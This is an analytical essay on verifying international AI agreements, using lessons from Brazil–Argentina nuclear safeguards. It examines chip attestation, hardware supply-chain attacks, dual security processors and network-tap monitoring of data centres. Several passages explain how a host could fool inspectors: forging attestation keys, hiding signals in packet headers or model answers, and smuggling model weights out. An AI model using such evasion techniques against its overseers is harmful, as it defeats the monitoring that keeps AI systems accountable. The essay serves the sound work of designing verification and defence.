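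The record is also hard to interpret. NTI, a non-profit organisation that tracks nuclear agreements, notes that ABACC's annual report in 2015 found no indication of diversion. If neither country was diverting material, inspectors would have found no diversion whether they were strict or lax. Borrowing inspectors from the industry could encourage strictness or leniency. An Argentine engineer who is hard on a Brazilian plant may expect a Brazilian to be hard on his own plant the next year, which might make him careful or lenient.

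Mutual inspection is still useful between friendly governments because relations can sour. If that happened after an election, Argentina would already have trained inspectors and years of Brazil's nuclear material accounts, which would be much harder to obtain at that point.

In the 1980s, observers in the United States and western Europe feared that Brazil and Argentina, once reconciled, might build a bomb together. The two countries' inspections of each other could not calm that fear, but IAEA inspections could. However, the IAEA's routine inspections cover only material that the two countries have declared, and partners in a secret weapons programme would presumably build it somewhere else.

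An *additional protocol* is the IAEA's main remedy for this problem. A state that accepts one gives the agency more information and lets it visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. Without one, according to *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich), the IAEA can report each year that the declared material in Argentina and Brazil remained in peaceful use, but not that all material did. ABACC doesn't fill this gap, though Kassenova (2016) suggests in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* that the two countries could one day give it authority to look for undeclared activities.

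### What the inspectors could see at Resende

Even at declared plants, the host can limit what both inspectorates see. In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende behind panels and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and weapons use. Brazil said it was protecting a commercial design. Later that year, the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the surrounding pipes and valves but not the centrifuges.

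Each side could cite the quadripartite agreement, which gives the IAEA a right to independent measurements but also requires, in Article 4(d), that safeguards take account of the need to preserve technological secrets. Article 7(c) partly resolves this conflict for documents by letting the IAEA examine sensitive design information on the state's premises without taking a copy away. An AI agreement could use the same rule for training code.

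A panel blocks every inspector's view, so adding a second inspectorate doesn't help. Inspectors have to rely on checks that don't require seeing behind it, such as comparing the uranium that enters a plant with the uranium that leaves. At enrichment plants, ABACC and the IAEA have also arranged unannounced inspections, and they wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles, which can show whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

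### The suppliers' decision of 2011

In June 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, gave the two countries' arrangement a form of recognition. The group wanted stricter conditions for selling equipment for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Under its new guidelines, which are not legally binding, a buyer should have an additional protocol, but "pending this" it can qualify with suitable IAEA safeguards, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board. ABACC was the only such arrangement, apart from Europe's, the members could have had in mind.

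Goldschmidt (2011), in *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers*, had urged the group not to do this. He argued that a regional arrangement could meet the purpose of an additional protocol only if it gave the IAEA the same access and tools, which ABACC's does not. He also feared it would set a precedent, since the group had already made an exception for India. He was criticizing a 2008 draft that treated a regional arrangement as a way "to achieve the same objective". The final text dropped that phrase and added "pending this".

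Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group interpreted the decision differently. A Brazilian official told Horner, in *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*, that the quadripartite agreement was a "more than sufficient guarantee" and that Brazil saw no obligation to sign an additional protocol later. An American official said the wording meant that the group would keep reviewing the matter. Kassenova quotes the group's chairman, who called the additional protocol "the norm". Five years after the decision, neither Brazil nor Argentina had signed one.

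Jonas and colleagues defend the decision. They argue that the group never treated the two instruments as equal, and only judged that ABACC's mutual inspections gave more confidence than ordinary IAEA safeguards alone. They add that Argentina and Brazil already had enrichment and reprocessing technology, and that nobody had raised any problems in the history of the agreement. That last claim overlooks Resende. Their co-author Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body, so he was defending his own organisation's work.

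The decision is weak evidence that ABACC works well. Argentina and Brazil belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked the new guidelines. Both had objected from the outset to making an additional protocol compulsory, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010).

The dispute also shows how a joint inspectorate can give two hosts a shared interest in resisting further checks. Kassenova reports that advisers to Argentina's president favoured signing an additional protocol, which might have helped the country's nuclear exporters. A group of Argentine academics and specialists objected that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built together.

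### How independent the two bodies are

ABACC and the IAEA are fairly independent by the earlier definition. Brazil and Argentina pay for ABACC in equal shares, but they provide only a small part of the IAEA's income, so neither country could leave the IAEA short of money.

ABACC is less independent of the hosts than the IAEA is. If a dispute over the quadripartite agreement goes to arbitration, Brazil, Argentina and ABACC together choose two arbitrators, and the IAEA chooses two. The negotiators evidently expected ABACC to take the hosts' side. An outsider who fears collusion between Brazil and Argentina should therefore treat ABACC as a possible participant and rely on the IAEA alone.

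That makes it important how much the IAEA depends on ABACC. Some of the shared arrangements could mislead both bodies at once.

| What they share | How it could mislead both | What might still expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that reach the IAEA through ABACC | ABACC alters a figure before passing it on | The plant's own records |
| Cameras | A hidden mode replays old pictures | Seals, weighing and samples |
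| The auditing system | It skips certain entries | An audit by hand |
| The inspection schedule | Someone tells the plant when both teams will come | Unannounced visits |

Joint purchasing makes the second fraud easier. ABACC's report for 2019 highlights Next Generation Surveillance System cameras at Argentina's Atucha plants, according to Dunlap. Euratom's single-supplier contract covers the same type of equipment.

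Sampling the same items also makes the two bodies less likely to detect a shortage. Suppose five of a plant's 100 containers hold less uranium than the operator has declared, each body can test ten, and a test always reveals a shortage. If both bodies test the same ten, they will miss all five bad containers 58% of the time. That falls to 34% if each picks its own ten at random, and to 32% if they test twenty different containers between them. But testing the same ten lets two laboratories measure the same material, so a false result from one would differ from the other's. The protocol therefore gives the IAEA a good check on ABACC's honesty but a weaker one on the plant's.

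The IAEA also adjusts the number and intensity of its inspections to take account of ABACC's, so it might inspect too little if ABACC exaggerated its own work. Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary, thinks the IAEA should rely more on regional inspectorates, which would give his agency more influence. In Marzo (2025), *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, he complains that the IAEA has ignored proposals since the 1990s to use their findings. The IAEA's reluctance is reassuring for anyone worried about collusion, because it would reach fewer findings of its own if it adopted ABACC's.

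Euratom works with the IAEA under a similar division of labour. Its inspectors cover 27 countries, and ABACC's directors told Dunlap that it does not answer to national nuclear authorities, whereas ABACC draws its inspectors from the two national programmes it checks. A conspiracy would also have to be much larger in Europe, where each country's inspectors work alongside those of many others. West Germany proposed a South American version called SUDATOM in 1974, but Brazil was not convinced, and the 1991 negotiators also did not go as far as creating a body like Euratom. The European countries without nuclear weapons have also accepted an additional protocol, so the IAEA can look for undeclared sites there. Like ABACC, however, Euratom shares some of its sources with the IAEA.

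### Fuel for Brazil's submarine

By April 2025, ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, according to Marzo. Over 350 of them were unannounced, and the IAEA took part in most. The next difficulty is monitoring the fuel for a submarine reactor that Brazil is building. Duarte, a former United Nations disarmament chief, explained in 2022 that Brazil had begun consultations with the IAEA that year on how to do this. The reactor will use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons without further enrichment.

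Article 13 of the quadripartite agreement lets a state use nuclear material for propulsion under special procedures instead of the ordinary ones. The state informs the IAEA through ABACC, promises not to use the material for weapons, and then concludes an arrangement with the IAEA that must not involve classified knowledge of the submarine. ABACC is not a party to that arrangement, so Argentina has no formal say in how inspectors will account for Brazil's military fuel. An AI agreement that exempted military computing would raise a similar problem, because a rival could not monitor the chips that worried it most.

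No country has yet concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* (2026), which lists Brazil and Australia among those still in talks. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, says in The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns* (2026) that inspectors need a way to confirm that a submarine returns with the same amount of uranium it left harbour with. They have some time to find one, since Brazil now plans to finish its submarine by 2037, though in 2009 it hoped to have it by 2021, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. President Lula promised money for it in August, three months after his government cut the defence budget.

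Governments also disagree about who should approve such arrangements. In November, China argued that the IAEA's board and all its member states should decide how to monitor the fuel for South Korea's planned submarines. The United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate the terms itself, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. If China's view prevailed, Brazil would probably need the same approval for its own arrangement, giving governments outside the quadripartite agreement a say in what the IAEA may check.

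## AI chips designed or made by one side

If ABACC and the IAEA lost confidence in a camera at a Brazilian fuel plant, they could replace it while the plant went on making fuel. Inspectors who rely on security features inside AI chips could not replace them so easily, because the chip that does the computing also produces the evidence about it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Improving the security of a future chip could also delay its release or make the chip slower, and one hardware specialist told Baker's team that it is "very difficult" to persuade manufacturers to give up performance for security.

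Dividing the work is harder with AI chips than with cameras or radiation detectors. Only a few companies design leading AI chips and fewer still make them, and the two states most likely to want an agreement are rivals that distrust each other's suppliers.

### How on-chip attestation works

In *attestation*, a chip uses a private key in its own silicon to sign a report of the software it has started.

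1. During manufacture, the chip receives or generates a private key. The chip's designer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the silicon checks that the designer has signed the *firmware*, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip records a hash of each piece of firmware before running it.
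3. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the host cannot replay an old report.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
5. The inspector uses the certificate to check the key, and compares the hashes with those of the approved firmware.

If all these checks succeed, the inspector has evidence that a genuine chip started approved firmware. The inspector still doesn't know what the chip computed afterwards, so the firmware would also have to record the chip's jobs. Baker and colleagues say that verifying those jobs is an unsolved research problem when the host may have deliberately obscured its code.

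The evidence is also only as trustworthy as the companies that make the chips. Suppose the United States is the host, its data centres use Nvidia chips, and China is the inspector. If Nvidia helped the American government hide a training run, the company could issue a certificate for a key stored on an ordinary laptop. The laptop could then send China reports that looked as if they came from a genuine chip. Nvidia could also approve firmware that leaves certain jobs out of the record, or design a chip that reports a hash that doesn't match what it is running.

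The host has the chips in its own building and can try to extract their keys, so it might not need Nvidia's help. A specialist told Baker's group that security researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component dedicated to protecting keys) they had got hold of. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high certification. Nvidia's AI chips don't have a dedicated module and instead use a processor with broader duties.

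If China is the host and its data centre uses Nvidia chips, American inspectors have less reason to doubt the reports, but China has to consider whether the chips send more than the agreed report or obey hidden commands. If the Chinese data centre uses Chinese chips, the United States has the same reason to doubt the reports that China had in the first example.

### Who holds each role

| Role | Main holders for Nvidia's chips | What a dishonest holder could do |
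|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Add a hidden mode |
| Design software and licensed circuits | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Arm (Britain) | Supply a circuit with a hidden flaw |
| Manufacturing machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (United States) | Withhold machines or repairs |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Alter the silicon |
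| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Add a circuit that interferes with stored data |
| Packaging | TSMC and its subcontractors, mostly in Taiwan | Substitute a different piece of silicon |
| Firmware | Nvidia | Approve a version that hides some jobs |
| Signing keys | Nvidia | Certify a false key |

Having companies from many countries on the list does little to protect an inspector, because Nvidia holds the design, the firmware and the signing keys, and none of the foreign companies could stop it from certifying a false key. Listing the coalitions that could deceive the inspector, as for the camera and the network tap, gives a coalition of two, the host and Nvidia. If the host is the American government, China would probably count the two as one party.

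TSMC would not be an obvious neutral either. Taiwan relies on American military support, and China claims the island as its own territory.

China's supply chain is similarly concentrated. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips and controls their firmware and keys, and SMIC, whose shareholders include Chinese state funds, fabricates them. Both companies depend on foreign machines to some degree. The Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. This dependence gives the Netherlands and its allies influence over how many chips China can make, but it does not let them see what those chips do.

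*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats the concentration of chipmaking as an advantage they should preserve. With few factories, an inspectorate has fewer sites to monitor and can follow new chips from the start. But concentration also makes it harder to divide a layer of verification, because it leaves few independent parties to vouch for the chips.

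### Nvidia and the alleged back doors

In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to locate an exported chip, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key could defeat the check by replying from a computer near the server.

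On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits on China. The regulator pointed to American calls for tracking features and to claims by American specialists that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It told the company to explain the risks and provide documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that building such functions into chips would be a gift to hackers.

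The regulator's announcement included no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia could not prove that there was none without disclosing its designs to a government that supports its Chinese competitors. Even complete designs would not have shown whether the chips on sale matched them.

In March 2026, a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) described this version as light regulation that did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a summary by the House committee on China that listed location verification among the bill's requirements. In November, the Trump administration had still not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls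 in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the current text would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Nvidia had already moved in that direction. That week it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for American government audits. Customers install the software openly, so it is not a back door. But if the American government used the chips' identity keys to enforce export controls, China would have good reason to refuse an AI agreement that relied on the same keys.

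Chinese data centres may also have fewer American chips to check. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and another measure in the defence bill would bar it from selling its more advanced chips there for at least 18 months. The more China relies on its own chips, the more American inspectors would have to trust reports signed with Huawei's keys.

### From the design to the finished chip

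Even if both governments trusted a chip's designers, someone could alter the chip later. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), a paper from Oxford, describes the possible attacks from design to manufacture and assesses the defences against them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) summarises three of these attacks.

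The first uses circuits that the designer licenses from another company. A modern chip contains many of these, and the designer may not be able to see everything inside them. In the second, someone at the factory changes the *dopants*, the traces of other elements that control how a transistor behaves. The transistor can then misbehave even though every wire and shape matches the drawings, so an ordinary image of the circuit may not show the change. In the third, the packaging plant replaces one piece of silicon with another before sealing the chip. Software updates cannot repair any of the three.

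Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several and applying the strongest checks to the chips and production steps where an attack would do the most damage. For example, a processor that holds attestation keys would deserve far more scrutiny than one that controls a cooling fan. They also suggest that neutral verification bodies, and ways to share production data without revealing trade secrets, could help overcome the industry's secrecy.

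Smaller-scale experiments support the finding. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested defences that designers use to make it harder for a factory to insert malicious circuits, using more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs and four kinds of attack. Every defence left the chips open to attack, and some made no difference. Those defences are now seven years old, but the 2026 survey still found no technique that was sufficient by itself.

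Flashbots, which develops technology for cryptocurrency markets, is more hopeful. Its *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* argues that "a verifiable supply chain is within reach" because researchers already have many of the pieces, though it accepts that securing the supply chain needs more fundamental research than protecting a finished chip.

### Certifying one's own chips or sharing a design

The simplest arrangement is for each bloc to certify the chips it makes. The United States is already developing the means to do this. On 25 August 2026, the National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and the first of three planned sets of practices to guard against them, according to Rambus, a company that sells chip-security technology. Such checks could reassure American agencies that buy the chips. China would learn little from them, because the certifier works for the side being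 checked. They may not fully reassure the Americans either. A specialist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warns that spies can work in domestic factories too, and that licensed circuits are hard to inspect wherever the chip is made.

Another approach is for both blocs to vet an open design for the part of the chip that does the attesting. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source security hardware projects, as possible starting points. Each side's specialists could study every line of that design, while Nvidia and Huawei could keep the rest of their chips secret.

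Aarne and Petrie note that a weakness can survive public review. People have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, one of them for generating random numbers. If China feared a similar weakness in an existing design, the two sides could create a new one and justify each choice to each other, as in the joint development of radiation detectors. This would reassure both sides about the design, but they would still need to know that the factory followed it and that the main AI chip could not bypass the trusted part.

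### Destroying a sample

To check the factory, inspectors could take finished chips at random, test them, and then image their circuits, which destroys the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in a thousand. If the sampling is random, the chance of catching fraud depends mostly on how many chips the cheat has altered.

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance of detection if imaging recognises one altered device in ten |
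|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Sampling therefore works best against a state that wants to run a large secret training job, which would need many altered chips. It offers almost no protection against theft of a model, because one altered device may be enough. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that a buyer who had arranged for a bad batch could not be sure of receiving it.

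The last column may be more realistic for changes to the dopants. Recognising an altered chip also requires a way to compare a scan of billions of transistors with the design. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

Destroying a chip to inspect it also cannot reveal whether somebody kept a copy of its key, because the chip would look the same either way. One remedy is to derive the key from tiny random differences between chips that arise during manufacture, so that nobody has to load it from outside. The designer would still decide which public keys to certify. The two blocs could share that role by requiring a certificate from each bloc for every chip, with representatives of both present when the chip first outputs its public key. Nvidia could then pass off a laptop as a chip only if the Chinese representatives also certified the laptop's key.

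### Two security chips that must agree

Aarne and Petrie also describe a design that needs less cooperation. Every device would contain two security processors with the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden function in the American processor would achieve nothing unless the Chinese processor had an identical one, and vice versa. The blocs could deceive outsiders only by colluding, as with Simmons's package of signing units.

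The two processors would have to produce identical output, so if the signature scheme uses a fresh random number for each signature, they would need to generate that number jointly. This would also close the scheme's subliminal channel.

Someone also has to make the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. They do not detail how the processors would be connected, and their rough estimate is that security overhead would rise from perhaps 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Either bloc could also cause a mismatch on purpose, which would lock the device and halt the host's work.

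Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the enclosures it makes to be hard for the other to open. Aarne and Petrie advise against doing the same with the security processors. If the United States supplied the processor that controls what Chinese chips may run, it could use a deliberate flaw to restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

### A trusted processor beside the AI chip

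The proposals for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, place the trusted part outside the AI chip's circuits. Aarne and Petrie wrote the last of three FlexHEG reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. A *guarantee processor* would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, check the data and instructions that pass through, and sign claims about them. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. If someone broke into it, the device would erase its secrets and stop working.

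Because the processor is small compared with an AI chip and does not have to be fast at training models, its designers could use simpler, better-understood circuits. The host and inspector could check it together without asking Nvidia to reveal its main design. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch the factory continuously, that its machines make only the agreed design, and that someone other than the manufacturer test every processor. These measures would reassure an inspector about the rival's chips and a host about the rival's monitoring, as long as both had staff on site from the start.

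The arrangement depends heavily on one small component, which Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls a single point of failure. He notes that nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if this component handled all its traffic. He compares the component with two alternatives. One would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to withhold permission to compute. The blocks would provide redundancy, but no single enclosure could protect them all. The other would reuse the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. This is cheap, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined opponent.

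The guarantee processor also needs updates, and whoever can sign an update can change what every device reports. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider requiring consensus or a supermajority among several approvers. As with signatures on seismic data, requiring several approvers makes blocking easier, and a blocked update could be the fix for a flaw that the host could exploit.

None of these designs is ready for an agreement between rival states. In an essay on the FlexHEG proposal, IFP, an American think tank, recommends a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, aimed at a mature prototype that industry could develop further. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to build such features into chips, with another four years before enough of the chips were in use. If work began in January 2027, the chips would therefore reach wide use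 between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari also argues that inspectors should want hardware that reveals tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no manufacturer can promise hardware that a state could never break into. Cankaya and colleagues try to monitor existing data centres without any processor that both sides must trust.

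## Monitoring AI data centres without a device both sides must trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world rather than its AI chips, because a secret training run is of little use to a government if the results cannot leave the building. Their *Secure Gateway Device* would sit on each of these cables and record a hash of all the data that passes. The inspector would keep the hashes, and the host would store the data so that the inspector could later pick any hash and demand that the host show, inside a closed facility, which declared job produced the corresponding data.

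They designed the device for data centres that run finished models for customers. The lead author has since developed the idea in a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya explains that monitoring a training run would require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links between the chips.

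### One answer on its way out

Suppose the United States is the host, China is the inspector, and a chatbot in an American data centre answers a customer's question. The question arrives encrypted, and the host's gateway decrypts it at the edge of the site. The device sits just behind that gateway, so it handles both the question and the answer as plain text. The answer leaves the site in six steps.

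1. The chips send the answer in *packets*. Each packet has a header, with addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which is a piece of the answer.
2. A component called the *warden* overwrites every header field that the sender could choose freely. It fills some with random numbers and sets padding to zero. It also keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place.
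3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A hash processor computes one hash for each agreed group of payloads.
5. The hash travels to the inspector on its own fibre, through a retimer that the host controls.
6. Host and inspector each note when the hash arrives. The device sends no timestamps, because their last digits could hide information.

Without the warden, the host could hide messages in the headers. When a data centre opens a connection to the outside, it picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits. The gaps between packets can carry information too. A fixed schedule prevents this, but the host could still vary the number of packets in each interval, or the order in which different customers' packets leave. The warden would also send a set number of packets for each connection, in an agreed order.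 The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

The inspector could also learn too much from the hashes. Nobody can run a hash backwards, but anyone can guess the input, hash it and see whether the result matches. AI models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, China could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and use the results to identify every token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend computing each hash from at least ten tokens, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

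### Splitters and coin flips

A *passive optical splitter* divides the light in one fibre between two others, which both carry the same signal at lower strength than the original. The simplest kind is a pair of fibres with fused glass cores. The splitter has no power supply and runs no software, so a specialist can check it under a microscope. An *optical isolator*, which lets light through in only one direction, stops anyone monitoring the signal from sending one back.

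Two splitters let each side check the fibre that carries the hashes. The first gives the Americans a copy of each hash the Chinese hash processor sends. They have the original answer, so they can compute the hash themselves and confirm that the processor sent nothing else. They may still suspect a signal in the light itself, such as a slight change in timing or wavelength, so their retimer converts the light into electrical bits and sends those on with its own laser, on its own schedule. But the retimer could change the hash, so the second splitter sends a copy of the retimer's output back to the Chinese processor for comparison.

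If either side chose the numbers for the packet headers, it could hide messages in them, as with the random numbers in signatures. A fixed public rule would prevent this, but outsiders could then predict the numbers and hijack connections. So the two sides generate the numbers with a *coin-flip protocol*. Suppose the warden needs four random bits.

1. The American generator picks 1011 and the Chinese generator picks 0110.
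2. Each sends the other a hash of its choice together with a long random string. Without the string, the other side could hash all 16 four-bit numbers and find the match.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its number and its string, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. Both sides combine the two numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. The result is 1101.

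To force the result to 0000, the Americans would have had to pick 0110 before they knew China's choice. If either side picks at random, all 16 results are equally likely. The side that reveals last could see a result it disliked and refuse to finish, so the parties should treat every refusal as a fault. The generators do all this in advance so that no packet has to wait, and the warden uses the numbers strictly in order. Both sides therefore know which number comes next and can check through splitters that the warden used it.

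| Component | Who would supply it | Who watches it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Random number generators | One from each side | Each side checks the other's number against its hash |
| Warden | Most naturally the inspector, since it stops the host's leaks | Both see its output and know which numbers to expect |
| Hash processor | Inspector | Host recomputes the hashes |
| Hash retimer | Host | Inspector compares the hashes before and after |
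| Splitters and isolators | Either side | Both examine them, in a laboratory if necessary |
| Store of past data | Host | Inspector holds the matching hashes |

The design removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, but they still have to trust the splitters and isolators. A piece of glass is much easier to check than a chip, and Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

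The splitters also protect the host from false accusations. If the Chinese processor sent a wrong hash so that the Americans would fail a later check, the Americans would notice and could object the same day. An outsider would still have to decide whom to believe. Cankaya proposes building each tap from several separate devices with different supply chains and comparing their hashes. If a neutral state supplied one of the devices, an outsider would have a third record to consult, as with Simmons's package of signing units.

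### Checking a sample of the records

The inspector picks hashes at random to check. For each one, the host brings the stored data into the replay facility, along with the model and the settings it says it used. Computers there repeat the job, rebuild the same packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the old one, the inspector has strong evidence that the data centre did the declared work. A host that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the check.

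If the host has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a host misreports *p* = 0.1% of its traffic, *k* = 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching it. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total traffic, so a huge site needs no more than a small one. But the same percentage hides more work at a huge site. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, for example, 0.1% is the work of 200 chips. Catching a host that misreports only 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 32,000 checks.

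A hidden job might send nothing out and so leave no false record. Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would still expose it, because a data centre that had done all its declared work would have had no time for anything else. This holds only if the declared work keeps the chips busy. If it takes up only half their time, the inspector can't tell from the hashes whether the chips were idle for the other half, and needs another way to measure how hard they are working.

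### What still leaks, and what exact replay would change

The warden can rewrite headers but not the answers that customers receive, so a dishonest host could hide information in the wording of those answers. Replay limits this only to the extent that it can reproduce the answers.

Replay is inexact because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add numbers in an order that depends on how the host has grouped its customers' requests. Replaying an honest host's work may therefore occasionally produce a different token, and an inspector who tolerates such mismatches gives a dishonest host some room to cheat.

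Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could hide 0.1 bits per token in the answers despite the checks, compared with about 17 bits per token if nobody checked. In a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst-case estimate assumes that every chip is fully busy and the host controls every answer. The other channels they examine could carry far less. Faked hardware failures, for example, could carry about 1,000 bits a day, compared with about 3.5 trillion for the answers.

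*Deterministic replay* would reproduce every answer bit for bit, so the inspector would have no innocent differences to allow for, and any altered token in a sampled answer would fail the check. Cankaya argues that this is practical if the host declares its model, chip type, software versions and how it divides the work among chips. The only other thing that changes during operation is how many requests the chips process together, which the host can log as a single number.

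He bases this on his own earlier paper, whose program reproduced the rounding of a small model with four billion parameters but was not built for speed. Some independent support comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has published software that makes a large model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact replay would also help when several parties repeat a job on different hardware, because rounding would otherwise make their results differ.

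### The building and the missing hardware test

All these figures assume that data can leave the data centre only through the device. The host owns the building and could try to send signals by radio, through the power lines or even as changes in temperature. Inspectors would have to control who enters and install sensors to detect suspicious signals. Cankaya thinks filters and jammers could hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but that stopping them completely would be much harder. A hidden job could therefore still succeed if its whole result fits in one short message. The device also doesn't stop secret instructions from entering the data centre, since customers can type whatever they like.

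Nobody had tested the device in hardware when Cankaya and colleagues published their design. They had simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. But engineers have built most of the parts separately. Researchers turned a programmable network switch into a warden that worked at full link speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack the scheme.

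### Who owns the replay facility

Whoever controls the replay facility's computers could steal model weights and customers' messages, or report a false match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, proposes a shared data centre that both sides have checked, alongside simple verification hardware at the monitored sites. The parties would have only one replay site to guard, but the host would have to send its secrets there.

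Cankaya prefers to keep the secrets inside the host's data centre. He would put three small clusters in a sealed area there, perhaps no larger than three racks of equipment. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Splitters send the same inputs to all three, and a result leaves the sealed area only if all three clusters produce it.

| Who cheats | What they can achieve | What they cannot achieve |
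|---|---|---|
| Host | Block the report of a real violation | Get a false "no violation" past the inspector's cluster |
| Inspector | Block a clean result | Fabricate a violation |
| Third party | Block any result | Change a result |
| Host and third party | Make the inspector's cluster look faulty | Get a false "no violation" past it |
| Inspector and third party | Make the host's cluster look faulty | Fabricate a violation that the host's cluster confirms |

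Neither rival needs the third cluster for its own protection. The cluster helps after a disagreement, when two matching results suggest which machine is wrong, though a captured third party would point to the wrong one. A disagreement always triggers an investigation, so blocking a result draws attention. Each deliberate disagreement can also leak one bit to the inspector, and Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate. If the inspector's machines work directly on secret weights, leaking very few bits could do damage.

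*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that this kind of repeated computation needs only one honest participant among several, whereas security features inside chips require trust in the vendor. However, an outsider cannot verify the result alone, so a government without a cluster in the room would have to trust someone else's report.

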